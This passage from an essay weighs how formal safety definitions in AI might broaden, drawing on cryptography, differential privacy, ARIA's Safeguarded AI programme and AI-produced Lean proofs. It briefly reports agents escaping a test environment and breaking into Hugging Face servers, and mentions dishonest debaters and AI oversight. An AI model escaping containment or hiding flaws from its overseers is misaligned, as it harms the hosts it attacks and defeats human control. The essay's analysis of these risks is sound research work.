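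His point about moving the problem is the hardest to answer. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit. That has some value, because a regulator can dispute the four assumptions about the car more easily than the weights of a network. But engineers could have listed many of those assumptions without proving anything, by asking what might go wrong, as Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

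The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, also held that current methods cannot give strong assurances about frontier systems.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme now verifies

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gave its purpose as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". The plan was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams received funding to develop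 methods for quantitative guarantees. Another group in the programme interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the skills the programme had meant to develop. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building general verification tools. As a demonstration, Dalrymple now favoured a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

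According to ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has also cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though it will support existing projects to completion. It is spending £22 million on eight new projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects' goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is funding Galois, a software research company, to develop a benchmark of how well AI reasons formally about code.

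Dalrymple explained the change by saying that work on information technology gets results sooner, which matters more if AI is about to change society quickly. ARIA adds that events have disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, considers cybersecurity urgent because AI is getting better at attacks. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme document from May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Nobody at ARIA gives the difficulty of physical guarantees as the reason for the change.

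But what people can prove also affected the choice. Ammann picked cybersecurity partly for its "unusually strong potential" to extend what is possible, and cites an American military programme as evidence that the approach works. The programme's verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter.

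The programme has therefore kept to one harm that both founding papers listed, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and set aside others they named. A sound firewall would protect a water system whether or not anyone can define "harm", but it would not stop an AI system from giving dangerous medical advice or misusing access that its operators have granted. The programme also still needs a world model, even with its focus on software, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

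This shift is due partly to which proof techniques are available and partly to the urgency of cyberattacks. It would be easier to tell these influences apart if the programme returned to physical harms once its tools improved. Ammann plans to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. But the programme ends in 2027, and she expects others to build the most consequential applications after that if it succeeds.

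## What happened to definitions in cryptography and privacy

AI safety is too young to show whether researchers widen a narrow definition once their tools improve, because finding out may take decades. Cryptography has a longer record. According to *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004), cryptographers began writing formal definitions of security in 1982. Before then, they could trust a scheme only because clever people had tried to break it and failed. Data privacy researchers have had a widely used formal definition since 2006. Both fields rely heavily on proofs, so their definitions faced the same pressures as those in AI safety.

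### What it means to keep a message secret

An obvious definition of a secure cipher is that nobody can recover the whole message without the key. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, points out that a cipher can meet this definition while encrypting only the second half of each message. Some texts required only that nobody could find the key, but a "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged also meets that requirement. Researchers proved that schemes met definitions like these, and attackers later broke the schemes.

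*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) aimed to protect partial information too. Its example was a card game over the telephone, which is ruined if a player can work out the colour of a hidden card. It called a scheme semantically secure if an eavesdropper who sees the encrypted message (the ciphertext) can efficiently compute nothing about the message that they couldn't also compute without it. An attacker may choose any question about a random message, such as "Is the card red?", and then see the ciphertext. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than one who always guesses the most likely answer. For the colour of a card, that guess is right half the time.

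Semantic security is hard to prove directly because it covers every possible question an attacker might try to answer about a message. Goldwasser and Micali therefore wrote a second definition, now usually called indistinguishability, which requires that no efficient attacker can find two messages whose ciphertexts it can tell apart. They proved that the second definition implies the first. If an attacker can answer some question better with the ciphertext than without it, its answers must depend on which message was encrypted. One can then find two messages for which its answers differ often enough to tell their ciphertexts apart. Later researchers proved the converse, so the two definitions are equivalent. Cryptographers can therefore prove indistinguishability, which is more convenient, to establish semantic security, which is the property people wanted. Nobody has a comparable theorem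 linking norm-ball robustness to human judgement.

The definition also showed that public-key encryption has to be random. If a scheme always encrypts "red" the same way, an attacker can encrypt the word with the public key and compare. In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, the receiver publishes a number n, the product of two secret primes, and a suitable number y. To send a 0, the sender picks a random x and sends the remainder when x² is divided by n. To send a 1, the sender uses yx² instead. Here is a toy version with n = 11 × 13 = 143 and y = 2:

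| Random x | Ciphertext for 0 | Ciphertext for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 114 | 85 |
| 30 | 42 | 84 |

Square numbers that 11 does not divide leave a remainder of 1, 3, 4, 5 or 9 when divided by 11. The receiver, who knows the factor 11, finds that 114 leaves 4 and 85 leaves 8, and so reads the bits as 0 and 1. For large n, nobody knew an efficient way to read the bits without the factors. The scheme was wasteful because it turned each bit into a number as long as n, but Rogaway reports that practitioners absorbed the idea that public-key encryption must be random. This is good evidence for clarification, because the idea changed what people meant by encryption even if they never read the proof.

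Goldwasser and Micali's definition assumes an attacker who only listens, but a real attacker can also send altered ciphertexts and observe the response. Damgård's *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography* recounts how Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an older version of PKCS#1, a standard for RSA encryption, by exploiting error messages from the decryption program. A stronger definition lets the attacker request the decryption of any ciphertext except the target. Goldreich says that people once considered such unrestricted attacks contrived, until they harmed real systems.

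### Attackers who must name their target

In identity-based encryption, anyone can send a secret message using only the receiver's name or email address and one set of public parameters. An authority gives each user a private key. A realistic attacker might obtain some users' keys first and then decide whose messages to read. Under a weaker definition, selective security, the attacker has to name the target before seeing the public parameters.

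The restriction came from how cryptographers prove such schemes secure. They show how to turn any successful attacker into a program that solves a mathematical problem they believe is hard. The program has to imitate the system, giving the attacker other users' keys and then a ciphertext for the target. But it must be unable to make the target's key, because otherwise it could decrypt the ciphertext itself and the attacker's success wouldn't help it solve the problem. So before the attack begins, the program has to divide identities into those whose keys it can make and those it can use as targets, which is easy if the attacker has already named the target.

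Otherwise the program has to guess. Suppose each identity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a possible target, and the attacker requests 1,000 keys. The guess works only if the target falls in the target group and the other 1,000 identities don't, which has a probability of

> 0.001 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 2,700

A proof can tolerate that loss. The loss is much worse in a hierarchy, such as a company that gives keys to departments, which then make keys for their staff. Waters notes in *Dual System Encryption* that the loss grew exponentially with the number of levels in all known schemes of this sort. If each level multiplied the loss by 1,000, five levels would multiply it by 10¹⁵, and the guarantee would be meaningless.

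In that 2009 paper, Waters avoided the division by imagining a second, "semi-functional" form of each key and ciphertext:

| | Normal ciphertext | Semi-functional ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| Normal key | Decrypts | Decrypts |
| Semi-functional key | Decrypts | Fails |

Real users only handle normal keys and ciphertexts. In the proof, Waters first makes the target ciphertext semi-functional, then changes the attacker's keys one at a time, showing at each step that no efficient attacker would notice. By the end, all the attacker's keys are semi-functional and cannot decrypt the target ciphertext. The program used in the proof can make a key for any identity, so it doesn't need to know in advance which one the attacker will target.

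This seems to revive the old difficulty, because the program could find out which form a key has by trying it on a semi-functional ciphertext for the same person. Waters prevents this by attaching a numerical tag to each key and ciphertext and making decryption fail when the tags match. The program can test a key only with a ciphertext whose tag matches, so the test reveals nothing. In real use the tags are random and almost never match. They are needed only for the proof, like the extra axiom in PrudentBot.

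Before 2009, Waters had already built the first efficient scheme with full security that did not rely on an idealised hash function, in *Efficient Identity-Based Encryption Without Random Oracles*, but its public parameters were large. The 2009 method gave short parameters, and full security for hierarchies, under simple assumptions. Lewko and Waters then adapted it to build a fully secure hierarchical scheme with short ciphertexts, where an earlier one had only selective security. This strongly supports the stepping-stone hypothesis, because the later proofs covered attackers that the earlier ones had excluded, and Waters reached full security by reusing the structure of a selectively secure scheme.

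### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have argued since 2004 that cryptographers overstate the importance of their proofs. In *Another look at "provable security"*, they wrote that the theorem-proof style of mathematics often had limited relevance to cryptography and frequently led to misleading papers. Their 2019 survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, collects cases where a correct proof used a definition that left out real attacks.

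The TLS protocol protects web traffic. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that its way of combining authentication with a common mode of encryption was secure, and assured users that current implementations were safe. His model omitted padding, the filler added to a message before encryption. In 2003 Canvel and colleagues showed that an attacker could alter a ciphertext and learn, perhaps from the timing of the reply, whether the server had rejected it for bad padding or a bad authentication tag. By repeating this, the attacker could recover some of the message.

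The 2006 version of TLS made the two rejections take nearly the same time. In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved it secure, but warned that their proof assumed decryption did not reveal why a message had failed. Two years later AlFardan and Paterson exploited the small timing difference that remained. The 2018 version of TLS dropped this mode of encryption.

Koblitz and Menezes present this as a cycle of proofs and attacks. The definition also improved over that cycle, since the 2011 proof took account of padding and stated the assumption that the next attack violated. But the improvement followed the attacks, so it came too late for anyone who had relied on the 2001 assurance.

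Digital signatures fit the critics' case better. The standard definition, from 1984, requires that an attacker can't forge a signature on a new message. It doesn't stop Bob from creating a key that makes Alice's existing signature look like his own. If Alice has signed a winning lottery number, Bob could claim her prize. In 2015 somebody found such an attack on a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any website, but the designers fixed the protocol before deployment. Koblitz and Menezes say the 1984 definition is still standard.

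Goldreich replied to the original article that inadequate definitions cause such failures, and that the critics were wrong to blame the proofs. Boaz Barak, in a *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS* about a related article by Koblitz, conceded that cryptographers had sometimes modelled attacks badly, but argued that precise definitions, studied with proofs, were the only systematic way to improve security. Koblitz and Menezes partly agree, accepting that proofs impose discipline and rule out whole categories of attack.

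Koblitz and Menezes disagree more seriously with Goldreich about what to do when an attack is hard to model. Some attackers measure a device's timing, power use or radiation. Proofs against them typically assume a limit on what leaks, such as half the bits of a key, and Koblitz and Menezes ask how anybody could know that a real attacker will stay within the limit. The same question applies to the radius of a norm ball. Koblitz and Menezes recommend ad hoc countermeasures instead of such proofs. Goldreich considers ad hoc design very dangerous, because the attacker acts after the designer has finished and will try something the designer didn't expect.

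Rogaway's experience supports Goldreich here. When the US National Security Agency released a scheme meant to keep messages both private and authentic, Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and others broke it just as quickly. He credits the definition of that goal, which researchers had written down only around 2000, because knowing exactly what counted as a break made one easier to find. But he also says that first attempts at complex definitions usually contain poor choices or errors, and that researchers will happily work on a goal that is nearly pointless.

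Damgård describes a case where a proof technique failed but the definition did not change. An attacker records encrypted traffic, then breaks into computers one by one, choosing each according to what the last one revealed. It seems obvious that the attacker learns only the messages sent to those computers. The usual proof would simulate the attack without access to the other messages, but the simulator has to produce ciphertexts before it has the messages they should contain. A special kind of encryption solves this, but it requires extra communication and new keys for every message. Practitioners use ordinary encryption anyway. Damgård thinks that is a reasonable risk if they understand it, but he still wants to know whether ordinary encryption is unsafe or merely hard to prove safe.

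### A definition of privacy that adds up

Differential privacy is a property of a method for releasing information about people. Dwork and Roth's textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, presents it as an answer to the need for a rigorous and meaningful definition of privacy. In its simplest form, a randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible outputs,

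> Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

A small ε means that the output would have been almost as likely without that person's data.

Randomized response, a survey method, satisfies this definition. Warner introduced it four decades earlier, according to the book's bibliographic notes. Suppose a survey asks whether people have cheated on their taxes. Each person tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheat therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4, so the ratio is 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

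The survey can still estimate how many people have cheated. If 40% of people say "yes", the true share p satisfies 0.4 = 0.25 + 0.5p, so about 30% have cheated. A "yes" from any one person is weak evidence that they cheated. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a neighbour had cheated should raise it to 25% after the neighbour says "yes".

The definition's great advantage is composition. Suppose a firm publishes the exact average salary of its ten engineers, and again after one leaves. Each figure looks harmless, but if nobody else's pay has changed, anyone can work out what the leaver earned. A privacy test that approves each release separately will miss this. With differential privacy, the losses add up. If two releases use independent randomness, the probabilities multiply, so the ratio for both together is at most

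> e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

An organisation can therefore set a limit on total ε and divide it across many releases. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives the exact worst-case privacy loss from a series of releases, for a version of the definition that also allows a small probability of failure. Composition is probably the main reason differential privacy prevailed over other definitions. It makes proofs easier, since researchers can analyse a complicated method in parts, but it also matters to the people in the database, whose data may be used many times.

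The formula doesn't set ε, however, and critics object that deployed systems can use values too large to guarantee much privacy. If a person answers the tax question ten times with fresh coin tosses, the total ε is about 11 and the ratio can reach 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Ten answers of "yes" would turn a 1 in 1,000 suspicion into a 98% probability, yet the method would still be differentially private. An organisation can therefore weaken a strong definition by changing one number, unlike in the case of selective security, where researchers started with a narrow definition and strengthened it. Even a small ε doesn't prevent every intrusion. If a study finds that nearly everyone in a village carries a certain gene, it reveals something about a villager who refused to take part.

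### Why these definitions widened, and whether AI's will

Attacks drove much of the change in cryptography's definitions. The attacks on PKCS#1 and TLS threatened systems that people used, so cryptographers could not dismiss them as outside the model. People constantly attack language models too, but few companies rely on certified image classifiers. When Tramèr and colleagues fooled a certified network by changing the digit itself, no customer lost anything, and researchers could keep the same definition.

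Shared standards also helped. A flaw in TLS affects everyone who uses it, and the protocol's designers can fix the flaw in the next version. VNN-COMP and VNN-LIB give verification researchers common rules for how tools compete, but those rules don't determine what a company may deploy. A standard can also preserve a gap, as the signature definition shows.

Researchers who worked on selective security called it the weaker model and could write down the stronger one, so anyone could tell when a new proof had achieved the stronger one. Robustness researchers have such a target for part of their problem, since Katz and colleagues defined a global version of robustness in 2017. They don't have one for the whole problem, because the broad definition of a fooled classifier depends on a labelling oracle. Nobody has a formula for "harmful" text. Rules about an agent's actions, such as never sending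 an unauthorised email, come closest to the conditions in cryptography, because people can state them exactly, attackers have a reason to break them, and software companies could agree on a standard.

An important difference from AI safety is that cryptographers never had to decide which facts about a message were sensitive. They could require that an attacker learn nothing beyond obvious details such as its length, and the system stayed useful because the intended reader had a key. A chatbot has no equivalent of the key, so a user who means harm can read its answer as easily as one who needs help. Hiding everything would make the chatbot useless, so its designers have to decide which answers to give.

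## Evidence on how researchers choose what to prove

The history of cryptography shows how definitions changed, but not why individual researchers chose their problems. Evidence about those choices can come from what AI safety researchers say about them, what they publish, and what they do when proofs become easier to produce. AI made proofs much easier to produce in 2026, so there is now some evidence of all three kinds, though the third kind is only a few months old.

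### What researchers say about one another

In his December 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth argues that most people in the field work on problems where progress is easy rather than on the ones that matter most. He offers two explanations.

One reason researchers end up working on tractable problems is selection. Wentworth imagines two newcomers to the field. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when somebody has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and changes subject. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The field fills up with people like Bob, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest.

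The other explanation is psychological. A researcher notices the hard part of a problem, sees nowhere to start, and switches almost by reflex to something easier. Wentworth thinks people with roughly the technical skills of a physics postdoc are less prone to this, and he wants to recruit them into a separate community.

Wentworth says he takes the streetlighting as given and links to other posts for the arguments. He also grants that, on the selection account, the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. The post therefore explains a streetlight effect without showing that there is one. The psychological account is also hard to test. Wentworth expects anyone who flinches to find a new justification whenever somebody refutes the old one, but a researcher with a good reason to start with an easier problem would look much the same.

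One commenter replied with nearly the opposite charge, that agent foundations is "a castle in the clouds" built on assumptions, such as unlimited computing power, that had stopped fitting real AI by the mid-2010s. This commenter argued that people stayed with it because speculation is fun and experiments involve drudgery, and that the move to experiments was a sound response to how AI had developed. Another commenter defended working on tractable problems, since adding an assumption or solving an easier version is a standard way to attack a hard problem. This second commenter blamed publication incentives for the real distortions, and believed that MIRI itself had concentrated on decision theory partly because that was the area it could best hire for.

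The accusation of doing what comes easily is much less persuasive when each camp makes it against the other. The camps still disagree about which problems matter, and neither can settle that by speculating about the other's motives. Even people who accept Wentworth's charge disagree about whom it covers, and one of them largely exempted interpretability. The attractions they describe (fun, quick results, available staff) also differ from already having a proof technique.

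Researchers' admissions about their own work are better evidence, because they are specific and nobody gains much by making them. Garrabrant, Barasz, Tramèr and their colleagues all acknowledged that convenience had shaped the definitions in their fields. But there are only a handful of these admissions, and researchers can't report an influence they haven't noticed.

### Gems and genes

Economists have studied the streetlight effect in settings where somebody knows what each option is worth. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) starts with a model in which people choose among projects in two rounds. Everyone sees the first round's results before choosing again, and people can share a project without reducing its value.

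In one of their examples, five people choose among five projects over two rounds. Each project has a 20% chance of being worth 15, a 10% chance of being worth 6, and is otherwise worth nothing. If nobody knows what any project is worth at the start, the five spread out, and each can expect about 14.6 in total. Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. Taking it in both rounds earns 12, while someone who explores alone can expect 11.4 (3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second). So they all sensibly take the known project, nobody finds one worth 15, and each earns less than they could have expected without the information.

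Hoelzemann and colleagues then had 180 participants play a similar game for 720 rounds. Groups of five searched five mountains for topazes, rubies and diamonds, in rising order of value. In some rounds the players learned at the start what one mountain contained. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference, and revealing a diamond raised earnings. Revealing a ruby had these effects, which depended on how many players could share a mountain before it became worthless:

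| Players who could share | Group earnings | Share of unknown mountains explored | Chance of finding a diamond, if there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Down about 5% | Down 38.6 points | Down 56% |
| 3 | No clear change | Down about 20 points | Down 24.5 points (weak evidence) |
| 1 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than if all the early finds had been weak. For example, a 1982 study linked Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol, to a gene that then drew most of the attention. Scientists didn't identify the gene responsible until 1999. Diseases with middling early finds might be harder to explain, so the researchers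 also used the fact that genes shared with mice are cheaper to study and scientists tend to study them first, and the result held up.

Local robustness looks much like the ruby in the experiment, because it has some value and researchers know they can get results from it. Science also has little of the rivalry that weakened the effect. By one estimate that Hoelzemann and colleagues cite, follow-up work gets about 79% as many citations as the first paper. A whole field could therefore stay with a middling definition.

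The comparison is limited in two ways. The players could see what a ruby was worth and knew the odds of finding a diamond, but nobody can put a value on the norm ball or on an unwritten definition, which might be a topaz. Also, data about earlier results misled the players, whereas the worry here is about proof techniques.

### Counting papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search they completed in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, including resistance to correction. About 10% of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments.

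Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,182 counted as AI safety, including:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) | 113 |
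| Agent foundations | 37 |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biorisk, combined | 28 |

The two reviews seem to describe different fields, mostly because they define safety differently. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which brings in a lot of work on noisy data. Silva put the robustness of narrow models, such as image classifiers, in a separate class, so most research on norm balls falls outside the 127. *Brainrot* (2026) counted over 2,000 safety papers at leading conferences in 2025 alone, whereas Silva counted 1,282. Neither review covers online forums such as LessWrong, where people publish much of the work on agent foundations.

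Even a perfect count of papers wouldn't show that researchers are neglecting a topic, because that depends on how much harm another paper on it would prevent. Whether thirty-seven papers on agent foundations would be far too few or more than enough depends on whether Wentworth or his critic is right. Hoelzemann and colleagues could score each gene by the strength of the evidence for it, and higher-scoring genes did lead to more patents and approved drugs, but safety researchers have no such score for definitions.

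Both *Brainrot* and Silva argue that the field neglects certain harms. *Brainrot* found only 10 articles on threats to cognitive and mental health, such as addiction and loss of skills. Silva found that eight of the safety papers mention race and none names Black communities, and argues that whether a harm counts as a catastrophe or as bias depends on who suffers it. Each argument needs a judgement about how serious the harm is, which counting papers can't provide. Silva's explanation also competes with the one based on proof techniques, because researchers may ignore a harm that they don't regard as their business, regardless of how easy it is to formalise.

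If only about a tenth of papers offer algorithms with proofs, the available proof techniques can't directly explain most choices of topic. Almost 94% of the safety papers in Silva's sample relied on automated metrics, so ease of measurement probably matters more across the field than the available proof techniques, as it did in Goodfellow's account of the norm ball.

### When proofs became cheap

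A sudden drop in the effort needed to produce proofs is a better test of causation than a count. If a shortage of proofs had kept safety properties narrow, researchers should define broader ones once proofs become easier to produce.

The fall in cost has been dramatic. Two AI projects in the autumn of 2026 translated famous proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes one, and Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) the other:

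| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Human proof | 129 pages, plus the work it builds on | About 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles |
| Time taken by AI | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million |
| People's part | Occasional high-level instructions from one researcher | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |

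Mathematicians had expected the Fermat project to take years. Translating the classification exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, along with many minor errors. But nobody in either project had to decide what to prove. Fermat's claim fits on one line, and Lean's main mathematical library already contained that statement.

AI also finds new proofs. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) report that OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts of AI-generated mathematics in October 2026. They compare this with a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that in both cases a model proposed candidates and a mechanical check kept the ones that worked. One success is enough to prove a theorem or break a system but, as with Pérez-Acle's forbidden action,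 no number of failed attacks establishes safety. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents escaped by combining vulnerabilities nobody knew about.

Better AI doesn't remove this asymmetry. Kang and Kim prove that if no algorithm can decide a type of question, such as whether a program can be attacked, then any search that stops after a computable number of attempts will miss infinitely many real answers, however well it picks its candidates. But AI has made it easier to find the attacks that a poorly chosen property leaves out, and in cryptography such attacks often led to better definitions.

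### Safety proofs in 2026

So far, AI seems to have changed how people write safety proofs more than which properties they prove. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) borrows its central idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone of a fact without revealing anything else. AI wrote first drafts of some of the proofs, but the human authors came up with the ideas and wrote the main impossibility argument themselves.

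*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) studies coding agents that improve themselves, and Lean has checked its main results. These include bounds on training error much like those proved decades ago for boosting, a way of combining weak predictors into a strong one. Where a result depends on statistics, the paper assumes the statistical part. Lean confirms what follows from that assumption, but researchers still have to find out whether the assumption holds for real agents.

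*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) concerns safety in an older sense, which requires that computers holding copies of the same data never disagree in certain ways. It describes an AI system that invents protocols and proves in Lean that they are safe. Experts supply the safety property in advance. They use linearizability, a standard requirement that every operation appear to happen at a single instant.

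Research on debate, which Wentworth's Bob studies, has a longer record. The original proposal in 2018 assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. With enough rounds, a judge with modest abilities could then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This result came from the existing theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Researchers later noticed that a dishonest debater might present an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. They have since studied debaters with limited computing power, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends the same theory to a single prover.

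*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a more basic objection: the theorems show that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that training will find it. Similarly, mathematicians know that in chess either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, but nobody knows which is true or what moves are required. The paper proposes putting learning at the centre of the theory.

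This is closer to the original concern, because people will have to train the debaters. It supports the stepping-stone view and suggests that Wentworth was too quick to dismiss Bob. But the new property addresses a conceptual objection that anyone could have raised in 2018, when proofs were harder to produce. A few papers from a few months can't show that making proofs easier to produce will never widen the range of properties, since researchers need time to change direction, but they do suggest that a shortage of proofs was not the only obstacle.

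### What automation may favour

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people can most safely automate the alignment research they can check by experiment or by formal methods. If they can tell good work from bad, they can use those judgments to train AI and notice when it cheats. He contrasts this with conceptual research, where people can only think and argue, and disagreements tend to last. His examples of conceptual research include "formalizing alignment-relevant concepts more clearly". By this division, choosing the definition that a proof is about is much harder to automate than checking the proof.

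For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a mathematics paper unrelated to safety, AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code. The human author chose the questions and checked the main definitions and statements.

Such a division could strengthen the streetlight effect. Suppose a researcher spends a month on a definition and a month on the proof. If AI cuts the proof to a day, a theorem about a new definition still takes more than a month, while another theorem about an old definition takes a day. Someone whose career depends on publications would then have more reason to keep the old definition. In Wentworth's selection account, this corresponds to Bob working much faster.

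Carlsmith wants to automate conceptual work too, and expects automated experiments to help by testing ways of evaluating it. He also thinks current AI is decent at philosophy, and notes that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments. Easier proofs could also help by letting a researcher try ten candidate definitions in a week and see what follows from each, though somebody would still have to judge which definition captures the safety concern.

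### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows, but not that it is the conclusion somebody wanted. In the stop sign example, the network's pixel values might run from 0 to 1 while an engineer stores the photograph on the other common scale, from 0 to 255. If one pixel has the value 200, the property covers only inputs where that pixel lies between 199.9 and 200.1. No valid input has such a pixel, so any network satisfies the property. A verifier would report a correct proof almost at once, but the proof would give no information about how the network classifies stop signs.

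Mistakes of this kind are common. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a 2026 audit that found hundreds of defects in collections of Lean problems, including statements that are true only because nothing can meet their conditions. When AI models translated problems into Lean for a 2025 collection, an automated tool that checked the translations' meaning rejected most of those Lean had accepted, and experts then found more errors. For some results, *Audit the Scaffold* includes an example that meets the conditions, which shows that they can be met but not that they are broad enough.

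*AIProver* (2026), a system that translates mathematics into Lean, uses a separate judge to check whether the translation matches the original text, on the grounds that no algorithm can decide this in general. Safety concerns are difficult to formalize even before this check, because "it should not be fooled" has no exact meaning for a translation to match.

Reviewers can reduce their reading with the tool presented in *Lean Atlas* (2026), which starts from a theorem and discards everything that matters only to its proof, leaving the definitions that could change the theorem's meaning. For Fermat's Last Theorem, these definitions involve little more than whole numbers and powers, and Anthropic could compare the final statement automatically with the one already in the library. The classification of finite simple groups needs more careful review because its statement depends on a list of 18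 infinite families and 26 individual groups, and a mistake in the list could make the theorem false or too weak.

To prove that an AI agent never leaks a secret, researchers would have to define the secret, a leak, and everything the agent can do. Reviewers would have no trusted statement to compare those definitions with.
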